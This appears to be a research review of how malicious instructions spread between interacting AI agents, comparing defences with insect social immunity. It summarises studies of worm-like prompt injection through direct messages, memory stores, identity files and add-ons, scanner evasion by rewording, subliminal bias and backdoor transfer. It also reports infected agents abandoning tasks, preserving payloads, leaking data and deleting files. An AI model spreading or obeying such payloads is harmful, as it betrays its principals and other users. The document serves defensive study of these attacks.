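# Containing compromised members in populations of interacting AI agents

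## Compromised AI agents and the idea of social immunity

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory and acts on someone's behalf. Agents increasingly read what other agents write, so a malicious instruction that corrupts one of them can spread to others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies a simple case in simulation. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report in which an attacker has placed an instruction, and the assistant stores the instruction in its memory. Later she asks for a handoff document, and the assistant writes the instruction into that too. Bob's assistant reads the handoff document and stores the instruction, although it never saw the report and cannot exchange messages with Alice's assistant. In the larger simulations, the attack reached most of the agents.

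Anyone who runs many agents therefore has to work out how the group can find its corrupted members, isolate them, restore them, or perhaps hear from them. Colonies of ants, bees and termites face a similar problem, and biologists call their collective response social immunity.

### What an agent reads

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a high-level goal from a human, splits it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, looks at the results, and repeats this cycle until it finishes or has to stop. A human checks far less often than the agent acts. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a simpler formal model, in which an agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a memory, and a message consists of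 a sender, a receiver and text. These three parts alone do not settle whether the receiver should treat the text as an order, a request or information.

That gap matters because of how a language model takes in text. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the principal's request, a web page fetched by a tool and a colleague's message all enter one sequence, and the model works out its next words from the whole of it. Ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model has only learned in training to give some parts of the text more weight than others. Syed and colleagues say that current models do not do this reliably. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text where an agent will read it, to get the agent to follow it as an instruction. Nobody can simply remove the exposure, because reading web pages, emails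 and records is a large part of what people want agents for.

Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, with 1,054 test cases and 30 agents, in which injected text took over a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and some newer models seem to resist better. *Mind Viruses* (2026) suggests that the stronger Claude models behave as though their prompts always included a warning against self-spreading instructions. But the attack on Alice's and Bob's assistants also spread among agents running the much more recent GPT-5.6 Luna.

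An agent that follows injected text may also give an attacker the use of its permissions. Aaron Costello, then at the security firm AppOmni, tested this on Now Assist, a commercial ServiceNow product in which agents can discover and recruit one another. A user with few rights wrote a support ticket containing an instruction. An agent that categorised tickets read it while working for an administrator, and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the user obtained the contents of a ticket they were not allowed to open. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni sells monitoring for such systems, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, but ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended. Costello, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), also described it as the expected result of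 default settings rather than a bug in the AI.

Agents also read persistent files, which are memory or identity files that they reload after a conversation has been wiped. In the framework that *AgentWorm* (2026) examines, certain workspace files go into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the model treats their contents as authoritative without rechecking their legitimacy. Wiping the conversation therefore cures an agent only if the payload, meaning the text or image that carries the malicious instruction, never reached such a file. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a poisoned private memory can also enter a shared store and influence an agent that was never exposed to the original attack, and an observer who inspects only the visible messages will miss this influence.

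### Compromised, mistaken and badly trained agents

A compromised agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions or goals instead of its principal's. It is a source agent if the attacker corrupted it directly from outside the population, as with Alice's assistant, and an infected agent if another agent corrupted it, as with Bob's.

Many earlier defences sorted agents only into benign ones and attackers, overlooking agents that the attackers had infected. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission. Attacking agents worked on a group for one round, followed by one of three conditions: no defence, a defence against the attackers alone, or a defence against both attackers and infected agents. Defending against the attackers alone did not stop the spread. After three rounds, the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the attacker's aim is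 achieved) was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks than under the joint defence.

Infected agents are harder to tell apart from mistaken ones than these definitions suggest, and the two can look identical in a single output. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as infected if its answers were clean at the start and a judge later finds that the attack has succeeded in them. Some of their test material consists of quiz questions with misleading arguments for a wrong answer, and an agent that changes its mind there may be listening as a good colleague would. Correcting the agent can help separate the two cases. A mistaken agent still works for its principal and better information puts it right, whereas a compromised agent keeps an instruction that continues to steer it, and perhaps to spread, after someone has corrected the answer.

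Groups can also fail with no compromised member. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite cases in which truthful reports led a group towards a false belief, and in which harmless fragments of a prompt became harmful once combined. To test whether a failure depends on interaction, they propose removing the link between the agents and seeing whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. Much of what looks like contagion might be several agents making the same mistake separately.

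Bad goals can also come from training. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a stand-in for the intended goal that works well enough in training but diverges from that goal in use. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that spams people to maximise "email responses". Such an agent has no payload in its memory, because the goal is in the model itself. A fresh copy therefore has the same goal, and every other agent built on the same model is equally suspect. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, stress that a model whose training went well can still be hijacked while it runs, through poisoned memories, manipulated tools or messages from other agents.

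### Social immunity in insect colonies

Social immunity means disease defences that members of a group carry out to benefit other members. *Towards Precision Nutrition*, a review of honeybee health, credits the term to Cremer and colleagues. Researchers have reported such defences in humans, bats, guppies and house finches, according to *Pathogen-specific social immunity is associated with erosion of individual immune function*, but they know them best from ants, termites and some bees and wasps. Colonies of these insects rarely die of disease, according to *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects*, even though they live in conditions that should favour epidemics: they are crowded together among close relatives, touch one another constantly and often nest in soil or wood full of microbes.

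The defences follow roughly the order in which a pathogen would meet them, starting with avoiding exposure. *Natural variation in colony inbreeding does not influence susceptibility* lists avoiding pathogens among the defences of individual termites. Ants also practise routine hygiene before any infection appears, which Willeput and Detrain (2026) studied in *Lasius flavus* in *Prophylaxis in ant societies*. Colonies more vulnerable to a fungus tended to remove corpses faster in the early phase, but the amount of grooming was unrelated to vulnerability. The counterpart for agents is to limit and filter what they read.

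If a pathogen gets in anyway, the colony has to detect which members are sick. Workers of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* detect sick brood by its surface chemistry. *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which removing the relevant compounds stopped workers from unpacking infected pupae from their cocoons, the first step in killing them. Dawson and colleagues add that sick worker pupae actively produce some of these compounds.

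Workers clean sick nestmates they can still save and kill those with fatal infections. They bite and disinfect doomed pupae while the fungus is still incubating and cannot yet infect anyone, so the killing carries no disease risk for them. Grooming is riskier. It removes infectious particles but requires contact, which can pass the disease on, as *Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* points out. AI agents have the same problem, since an agent has to read a colleague's suspicious memory to inspect it, and reading it could compromise the inspector too.

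Colonies also control who meets whom. Their usual pattern of contacts slows transmission even when no member is ill, which biologists call organisational immunity. They can also respond to contamination, as when ants rearrange their contacts or isolate contaminated workers. Resistance can spread too. *Adaptive social immunity in leaf-cutting ants* refers to evidence that insects with no experience of a parasite become more resistant through contact with nestmates that have met it. Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* reports something loosely similar from a test on a live internal platform with over 100 agents working for different people. A few agents began to post warnings about suspicious content and privacy, and others later echoed their language when refusing attacks that had worked before.

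*Dynamic pathogen detection and social feedback shape collective hygiene in ants* describes how ants protect their colony through simple individual decisions based on local, noisy information, with no ant directing the others. Much of the appeal for people who design agent systems is this reliance on local information, because a single agent usually cannot see the path a message took to reach it.

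### How far the comparison holds

Of the conditions associated with social immunity, dense contact carries over best to AI agents. On Microsoft's platform, a timer woke each agent every few minutes, and the agents met in forums, direct messages and a marketplace. Similarity carries over too. Yang and colleagues note that agents with the same model, prompts or sources tend to behave alike, so a payload that works on one will probably work on its neighbour. Whether agents share an interest in the group's survival depends on who owns them. A team that one company runs for one purpose has something like this shared interest. On an open platform, each agent answers to a different person, and their common interest may be little more than keeping the platform working.

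The comparison fails in at least three ways. The first is that operators can copy and restore agents, whereas an ant colony cannot recover a pupa it has destroyed. The INFA-Guard system replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the group member that looks least suspicious, including that member's model, role, memory and tools. Removing an agent should therefore do much less harm than destroying a pupa, even when the removal is a false positive, meaning that the agent was healthy and wrongly judged to be compromised. The group still loses whatever only the removed agent knew, and copying reproduces everything in the template, including any payload that nobody has noticed.

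Attackers also design their payloads, whereas a fungus adapts through variation and selection, without foresight. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI agent repeatedly revised a candidate attack after examining where transmission had failed, separately for each target model, and the researchers stepped in when the search stalled. A defence's success against past payloads may therefore be weak evidence that it will stop new ones. *Mind Viruses* offers a counterargument. In its experiments, ideas without clear instructions to propagate died out, so a warning against self-propagating instructions targets something that every successful payload needs. Such a warning did give some general protection there, though the paper does not rule out a subtler payload that evades it. The argument looks weaker for payloads that present each step of their own spread as an ordinary office procedure.

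The last difference is that agents did not evolve as kin. According to Dawson and colleagues, an animal is more likely to sacrifice itself for its group if it is closely related to the other members and has little future reproduction to lose. Worker ants meet both conditions. Among unrelated animals, the sick often hide their condition. Two copies of one model are more alike than any two ants, so they share vulnerabilities, but they lack the evolutionary history that favoured sacrifice in ants. If an agent cares for another agent, isolates it or reports itself, it does so because of its training, its instructions or the rules of its platform, and a payload can counteract the training and instructions.

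### Designs that borrow from immunity

Several groups have nonetheless built or proposed explicitly immune-inspired defences. The Agent-Native Immune System of Shen and colleagues is the most elaborate. It has six layers: hardware that proves an agent's identity, barriers such as sandboxes, fixed rules, defences that the agent generates against new attacks, audits of the traffic between agents, and the sharing of "vaccines" across the group. A vaccine is a rule, a prompt or a small change to the model's internal workings. Before deployment, a simulator tests each vaccine on harmless behaviour and rejects it if it blocks more than a set share, typically 1 to 5%. Most of this resembles the immune system of a single body, and only the top two layers are social in the insects' sense. The system is still a blueprint, and Shen and colleagues write that they have not yet run large-scale experiments.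 The "Agentic Immune System" in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* has a narrower aim. It monitors activity inside the model to catch an agent that is about to leak passwords or keys.

*Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests a group defence. Each agent scores what it receives from a partner for signs of normal behaviour, signs of something odd, and signs of a known attack. Once enough evidence has built up, the agent turns it into a threat score between −1 and 1, adjusts its trust in the partner, and swaps trust ratings with randomly chosen peers. With one malicious agent in the group, the full system identified it in 94% of runs. Agents that relied only on their own experience identified it in 73%, and agents with no record of trust in 18%. The share of trials in which the malicious agent steered the group's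 decision fell from 65.4% with no record to 1.5% with the full system. Most of the improvement came simply from agents keeping track of one another. But the malicious agent in these trials only tried to mislead the group and carried no payload built to copy itself into other agents, and Darabi and colleagues leave attackers who collude to future work.

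## How compromise passes from one agent to another

A payload spreads only if the agent that receives it adopts it and then sends it on in a form that also works on the next agent. Many attacks succeed at the first step but fail at the second. On some routes, ordinary software copies the payload exactly, so the fifth agent receives the same payload as the first. On others, a language model paraphrases it, and each paraphrase can weaken the instruction or change what it is about.

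Self-copying payloads date from 2024. Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that text could replicate through a group of cooperating agents, and Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a worm that targets email assistants. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that an image could also replicate, in simulated populations of up to a million agents. *Mind Viruses* points out that the memory system did most of the copying in this early work, because it stored incoming text and images verbatim. Gu and colleagues also tried a written prompt meant to persuade agents to spread harmful content, but it infected none of them.

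By 2026, written persuasion was working on much stronger models. Agents had also gained add-ons from public marketplaces and editable files that shape their later sessions, so a payload now has more places to persist. Researchers have also begun to attack software that people use. *AgentWorm*, first circulated as *ClawWorm*, targets OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active instances.

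### Direct messages

The simplest route is a message from one agent to another. Microsoft tested this route on its internal platform with a message framed as a relay game. The message told the receiving agent to fetch private data about its principal's wallet, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The testers sent it once, to one agent in a group of six. All six agents disclosed the data and forwarded the message. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

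So a chain of this kind can sustain itself on a working platform with no further help from the attacker. Microsoft presents the test as a case study and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. The platform's agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants. The loop also ran so quickly that the message probably never had to survive a wiped conversation, which is a serious obstacle for slower payloads.

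An attacker's message can also affect a second agent without anyone copying its text. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker told an agent called Charlie that it was the "onboarding buddy" of an agent called Bob, and should ask about Bob's set-up and report back. Charlie turned this terse instruction into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, Bob disclosed its principal's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. Bob never read the attacker's own text, so a filter looking for that wording would have found no match. The compromise spread no further because the attacker had not told Charlie to recruit anyone else.

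The first of two experiments in *Mind Viruses* measured spread by message more systematically. Six agents, with 30 turns each, worked through a queue of programming tasks in a shared workspace. The researchers gave one agent a different system prompt, containing a belief and a drive to spread it, and took away all its tools except direct messaging. Another language model, Kimi K2.5, produced variants of these prompts over about nine generations, and the researchers kept the ones that spread best. Two of the beliefs were benign (a concern for AI welfare and a love of whales), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans).

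The researchers used each agent's private memory file to decide whether the agent had adopted the belief. At the end of a run, each agent was warned that its context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write down what mattered to it. A judge model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which required clear advocacy of the belief, counted as infection. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods noisy. The memory test can miss an infection if the agent neglects its notes. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, recorded nothing about AI welfare, apparently because it was bad at using the memory file.

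Harmful content spread less well than benign content, and how much less depended on the model. The benign beliefs spread in nearly every model tested. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers made the payloads. Their attempts to evolve harmful payloads against Haiku always failed, so they evolved them against Gemini 3 Flash alone, and the payloads were not tailored to the other models.

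When a harmful belief took hold, it changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Some Gemini agents abandoned their programming tasks, planted scripts to preserve the new belief, and talked about converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined. They rarely went further, but in one of 20 trials, agents sent commands to the service that describes the cloud machine they were running on. The whale payload led Haiku agents to write code for translating whale calls and to plan to contact whale researchers, though they had no email to do so.

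The experiment also compared two layouts. In the first, the source agent could message everyone. In the second, it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, so the belief needed at least two hops to reach them. Adoption in the second layout was low because the belief usually failed to spread from that colleague to the others. Much of the spread in the first layout therefore came directly from the source agent, which kept messaging everyone, rather than from other agents passing the belief on.

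### Memory and retrieval stores

Many agents store more past material than they can read at once, so search software picks the items that best match the current task. An attacker who gets a payload into such a store needs the search to find it. Gu and colleagues simulated agents that each had a short text history and an album of recent pictures. In every round, the agents were paired at random. One agent in each pair wrote a plan based on its history, and the search software chose the picture from that agent's album that best matched the plan. The agent sent its partner the picture with a question about it, and the partner answered and added the picture to its own album.

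The search had to select the malicious picture whatever the plan was, and the picture then had to make both the questioner and the answerer produce a harmful sentence. The researchers started with an ordinary picture and adjusted its pixels, or only a thin border, until it did both across hundreds of recorded chats. Passing on a picture was part of every conversation, so the malicious one spread as an exact copy without any agent having to agree to spread it.

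In a population of 256 agents, the researchers planted one picture in one agent's album. By the sixteenth round, about 90% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once, and by the twenty-fourth nearly all had. In the million-agent run that gave the paper its title, the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 agents' albums at the start to save computing. Almost every agent was producing the harmful sentence before the thirty-second round.

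Transmission through a store can fail when the store discards the payload. The albums had a fixed size and discarded their oldest picture when full. When they held only two pictures, about half the agents were producing the harmful sentence in round sixteen, compared with 80 to 90% when they held ten. The attack could also fail when the researchers allowed only very small changes to the picture, which sometimes kept spreading between albums even though the agents stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. Counting harmful outputs would have missed most of these carriers, although some produced sentences close to the target that the exact-match test did not count.

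Text in a store faces the same difficulty. *AgentWorm* describes earlier worms such as Morris II as limited to a single hop, such as forwarding a poisoned email, which stops once the assistant's search no longer returns the email. That may understate the earlier work, since the picture in *Agent Smith* kept spreading for many rounds because Gu and colleagues had optimised it to come up in every search. But an ordinary paragraph in a busy inbox has no such advantage. The handoff document that infected Bob's assistant suggests one way round the problem.

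### Persistent files

An agent reloads its persistent files after a wipe, so a payload in one of them returns without the agent searching for it. The second experiment in *Mind Viruses* tested this in a loose network where agents meet briefly and then forget the meeting. Two agents, each on its own isolated machine, could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their conversations, leaving only their files, and paired any newly infected agent with a fresh one. One file was a memory file that started empty, which an agent could choose to read. The other was an identity file, modelled on OpenClaw's, which went into the system prompt at every start.

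At each hop, the researchers ran a fixed number of these meetings, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. They used the share of meetings that produced a new infection to estimate the chance of transmission at that distance from the source. A judge model counted an agent as infected if its files reflected the payload and would probably lead it to spread the payload when it next woke up.

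Four payloads instructed the agent to write a cryptocurrency advert into a file, secretly tag the user's code, delete files from the user's home directory, or run an install script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rate of spread dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly level. How harmful the action was still mattered, though less than one might expect, because a harmful action could pass for a useful one. The deletion payload, for example, was framed as routine tidying of a shared machine. A payload meant to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku in repeated attempts but had some success on Gemini.

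The place where an agent stored the payload made a large difference to what happened next, as these figures from *Mind Viruses* show.

| Where the sender held the payload | Share of infected senders | Next agent infected | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, planted by the researchers | (source agent) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, written by the agent itself | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
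| Ordinary file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference between 55% and 17% comes from the sender's behavior. An agent with the payload in an ordinary file often woke up, overlooked or dismissed the file, and never mentioned it to anyone. In meetings where the sender did share the payload, the next agent picked it up about 71% of the time when it came from an identity file and about 55% of the time when it came from an ordinary one. The comparison was not controlled, because the agents chose where to put the payload, and those that kept it out of their identity file may have received a weaker version. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the identity file is part of the system prompt, the one text an agent cannot fail to read.

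Susceptibility did not closely follow capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers planted the payload in its identity file, it deleted the text and did not spread it, and some of these agents also warned the other party. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. A model may therefore refuse an ugly ideology but still accept a dubious maintenance routine. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

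An agent's setup also affected infection and spread. Agents with a blank identity file were easier to infect than those with OpenClaw's default one. A colourful personality gave no protection, and an agent playing a pirate accepted the install-script payload in pirate dialect. Agents with work to do spread payloads less. The transcripts suggest that this was mostly due to distraction, as an infected agent would find its leftover task files, resume the task and fail to pass the payload on. Agents were more suspicious when the researchers presented the contact as part of a social network. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the identity file completely stopped the four action payloads.

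#### How messages change over hops

Beliefs were harder to transmit than actions because they changed as they passed between agents. When the researchers moved the beliefs from the coding team into the chain, AI supremacy and German supremacy failed to infect even the first agent, and the whale payload lasted only a few hops. AI welfare, Chinese supremacy and American supremacy reached the tenth hop, but in a weakened form. When the researchers asked each infected agent questions designed to reveal the belief, the scores were low and tended to fall further as the number of hops increased.

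The researchers then evolved new payloads in the chain itself. Some of these kept their meaning over ten hops, but many did not. In one run, a message about AI rights lost its political content and became a custom in which each agent records that it has met the next. In another, a message about America's technological dominance turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. The messages changed partly because agents merged them with the instruction to be helpful in their default identity file, and partly because each agent reworded them into something it found more acceptable. The infection rate did not fall as the meaning was lost, so agents kept spreading messages that were no longer what the attacker had wanted.

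The payloads that lasted contained an instruction to copy the text word for word. This instruction, which the evolutionary search produced by itself, explains why the action payloads kept a steady rate.

Even exact copying leaves some room for change. In runs where the researchers wiped every file except the identity file each time, all four action payloads survived 20 hops. Two stayed mostly identical to the original, and the other two drifted. When the researchers compared the surviving versions over a single hop, some infected more agents than the original had. The successful changes included softer wording, the name of an agent that vouched for the text, and a growing list of agents that had passed it on. These runs suggest that a designed payload can also adapt by selection, as a fungus does, although the artificial wiping probably helped.

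#### Files that stay infected

*AgentWorm* tested an attack that uses persistent files in the real OpenClaw software, on an isolated testbed. The payload went into the file of operating rules that the framework loads at every start. One part of the payload ran at start-up, and the other told the agent to add the payload to whatever it posted in shared channels. A trial counted as a success only if the payload reached the file, ran after a restart and then appeared in the agent's reply to an ordinary message. Of 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

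An infected sender also had up to eight turns to persuade the receiver and could start over twice, which raised success with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if it will receive the same request again.

In all 90 trials, the payload was still in the file after five restarts, and on average it ran again in 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 deleted the payload. The difference probably lies in the models, since *AgentWorm* tested none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Some agents also passed the payload on without running it. Kimi-K2.5 often let the text into its file and refused the command it contained, but still followed the instruction to tell others. Blocking harmful commands can therefore leave such an agent appearing uncompromised while it continues to spread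 the payload. In the tests, transmission failed completely only when the researchers confined the agent's tools to a sandbox, so that its changes never reached the real file.

### Installed add-ons

A skill, OpenClaw's name for an add-on, is a package that gives an agent new abilities. It may contain code, but much of it is plain instructions for the agent to follow. In *AgentWorm*, an infected agent recommends a malicious skill to a newcomer. The newcomer follows the skill's set-up steps, one of which writes the payload into the file of operating rules. The infected agent needs to send little more than a recommendation, and the package stays the same on the marketplace however many agents install it. A link to a web page the attacker controls works in much the same way.

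The researchers ran 90 chains of up to five hops to compare these two routes with a third, in which each agent had to write out the payload itself. The chains apparently used the default model, Minimax-M2.5, which was the most compliant of the five. The first column of figures covers all five models.

| What the infected agent passes on | Trials that passed all three checks | Average length of chain (maximum 5) | Success per hop |
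|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| A recommended add-on | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| The payload, written out | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

When agents wrote the payload out, it weakened with each hop, but links and packages did not. The written payload began as an order from a coordinator and became a suggestion from a peer, and its instructions about which file to change grew vaguer. This happened even though the infected agent asked each receiver to paste back the changed file and checked it word by word.

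Add-ons also had the highest overall success rate, at 87% or more for four of the five models and 53% for Kimi-K2.5. Agents that distrusted instructions in a chat accepted the same instructions from a set-up guide. The 82% figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. It may therefore not fully account for whether an agent would choose to install one.

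Other software makes this route harder. The researchers adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework that scans each skill at installation and loads its full text only when the agent needs it. The original payloads failed the scan every time. Reworded versions passed because the scanner checks commands for suspicious patterns, and the instruction to spread is ordinary prose. The reworded versions succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw with the same model. Loading on demand accounted for some of the drop, since an agent might never need to open the malicious skill.

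### Shifts of disposition

An agent might also pass on a preference that nobody has stated. In what researchers call subliminal prompting, a model can come to favour one thing after reading text about something unrelated. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested all thousand three-digit numbers on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find which most increased its tendency to name a particular animal as its favourite. For lions, one such number was 613. They then told the first agent in a chain of six to love the number and to spread that love, with each agent talking only to the next. Afterwards they asked every agent about its favourite animal, excluding the conversations (under 1%) in which any agent had mentioned the animal.

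The preference for lions passed down the whole chain of agents, weakening at each step. Averaged over ten of the chosen numbers, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as a model with no prior conversation, and the sixth about three times as often. Random numbers, used as a control, also raised the rate, because almost any odd conversation shifts a model's answers a little, but the chosen numbers raised it significantly more. Earlier work on the effect did not always report such a control.

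The multiples are less alarming than they sound because the starting rate was very low. The strongest number made the first agent name lions 1,386 times as often. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the model must originally have named lions in fewer than one answer in a thousand. With the same number, the sixth agent named them 9.4 times as often as the original model, which is still under 1% of its answers. Weckbecker and colleagues also report that the method can make later agents in the chain less truthful on questions about common misconceptions, which would be more worrying than a preference for lions.

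The agents here pass on the number, and they discuss it openly. A filter for malicious content would let it through, though a person reading the messages might notice the agents' unusual interest in 613. The link between number and animal is specific to one model, so agents running a different one could repeat the number without picking up the preference. In the test, each agent also still had the conversation in its context when it was questioned. Clearing the context would presumably end the effect unless the agent had written the number down.

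The leaning could last longer if one model's output became another's training data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task both passed from model to model in this way, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method, which uses a prompt to give the first model its bias, worked in only one of four models and failed for compound ideas such as AI being superior to humans. Compromise of this kind would be slow and unreliable, but wiping files and conversations would not remove it.

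For cruder biases, an agent's position in the network may matter more than the wording. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) injected biases into networks of agents that make and revise decisions. In a network with one central agent connected to four outer ones, injecting a bias into the central agent shifted the outer agents' decisions by about 27%, whereas injecting it into one, two or three outer agents barely changed the central agent's final decision. Dense networks limited the spread, which seems to contradict the result from the coding team, where the belief spread most when the source agent could reach every other agent. A likely explanation is that an agent making an ordinary judgement weighs a biased neighbour against several healthy ones, while an agent that accepts an instruction needs to receive it only once.

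### Evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of members at its peak, should be a good place for a payload to spread. *Mind Viruses* examined 1.4 million posts collected up to 18 March 2026. The study excluded a spam campaign that made up half of these, searched the rest for typical phrases and had a model judge the results. This left about 2,000 attempts to start something self-spreading, posted by some 400 authors. The study then looked for later posts with the same links, names, runs of words or general meaning.

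The study found several attempts to spread instructions from agent to agent, but no clear success. The most prominent asked agents to post in a particular forum, attach the full invitation to every future post, and save this rule in memory. Most of the posts in what first looked like an outbreak came from seven accounts that posted at the same regular rate and were probably controlled by one person. A few other agents followed the instructions, but all the others stopped posting when the seven accounts did, which means the instructions had spread one hop at most.

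A mock religion called Crustafarianism spread a little better. It had more independent posts, and these continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular among people, so some of the spread may have gone through human owners who liked the website. Its install command overwrote the agent's identity and memory files, but agents other than the promoter made fewer than ten posts containing the command.

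The same researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to evolve payloads that would spread through its posts. They used Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both of which had been easy to infect in the chain. Some posts infected the first agent that read them, but none led to a second infection, even with blank identity files and a harmless message. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and the other posts on the site influenced what they wrote next. One infected agent turned a simple welcome ritual into a long reflection on its own impermanence, which later readers would not have recognised as an instruction.

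Only one variant had any success, and it used an install script to copy itself instead of relying on the agents. An agent that followed the post ran the script, which replaced the agent's identity file with an infected one. This worked over one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4, and never with Haiku. It should in principle continue over further hops, since every victim starts with the same file, but the researchers did not test that.

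The results from Moltbook and the laboratory are fairly consistent. In the chain and the relay game, each agent had a single correspondent or received a direct request, and agents in the chain had little else to do. A public feed has many competing posts and gives agents good reason to be distrustful. An attacker on Moltbook also has little need for a payload that copies itself, because any post can reach any agent and a few automated accounts can flood the site. Spreading through several agents becomes useful inside an organisation, where an attacker may be able to reach the agent with valuable permissions only through other agents. Moltbook offers little evidence about that setting. The survey of Moltbook posts could also have missed a good deal. It began with explicit phrases about spreading and overwriting, so it might have missed a less explicit payload, and it covered public posts,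 whereas Microsoft's relay message travelled privately between agents.

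## When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Whether an outbreak grows or dies out depends on how often the payload fools the agents it reaches, and on how many agents each infected agent reaches before someone cures or isolates it. A payload that fools only a tenth of the agents it reaches can therefore take over a population if infected agents reach enough others, and even one that fools half can die out if they reach too few. Several groups have adapted simple, long-established epidemiological models of this balance to AI agents.

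### The pairwise-contact model

Gu and colleagues wrote down the basic model for the simulated chats in which their malicious picture spread. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, give it in a round-by-round form:

p(t+1) = p(t) + ½ · b · p(t) · (1 − p(t)) − g · p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of agents infected at round t, b is the chance of transmission per contact, and g is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round.

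The middle term is the average share of agents newly infected in each round. N agents form N/2 pairs, and only the answering agent in a pair can catch the payload, because only it saves the picture. A new infection therefore needs an infected asker (chance p), a healthy answerer (chance 1 − p) and a successful transmission (chance b). That gives N/2 × b × p(1 − p) new infections on average, which we divide by N to get the share. The one half remains because an infected agent spends about half its rounds answering, when it can't infect anyone. If payloads could pass in both directions, the half would disappear.

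The last term takes away the agents that recover. They go back to being healthy and can catch the payload again.

While few agents are infected, 1 − p is close to 1, and the infected share is multiplied each round by about 1 + b/2 − g. The share grows only if b exceeds 2g. As the payload spreads, infected agents more often meet partners who already have it, and growth slows. Growth stops when ½ · b · (1 − p) equals g, at p = 1 − 2g/b. The starting number of infected agents affects how soon the outbreak reaches this plateau, but not how high the plateau is.

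As an illustration only, suppose b = 0.55 and g = 0.05. The value of b is the rate at which agents in *Mind Viruses* passed on a payload from their own identity files, in meetings quite unlike these chats, and the value of g is an assumption. Early growth is 0.275 − 0.05, or 22.5% a round, and the plateau is 1 − 0.10/0.55, or about 82% of agents. If 1% of agents are infected at the start, the equation gives 7% infected after ten rounds, 36% after twenty and 73% after thirty.

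To stop this outbreak, a defender has to find and clean more than 22.5% of the infected agents each round, on top of the 5% that recover anyway. Cleaning a smaller share still helps, but the infection never dies out.

| Infected agents cleaned each round, beyond the 5% that recover | Early change per round | Where the outbreak settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | +22.5% | 82% |
| 10% | +12.5% | 45% |
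| 20% | +2.5% | 9% |
| 25% | −2.5% | Dies out |
| 30% | −7.5% | Dies out |

Just past the threshold, the decline is slow. At 25% the infected share takes about 27 rounds to halve, and at 30% about nine.

The removal rate is the share of agents the defender checks multiplied by the share of infected agents that a check recognises. A detector that recognises half of infected agents would have to examine at least 45% of the population every round. One that recognises a fifth would fail here even if it examined everyone.

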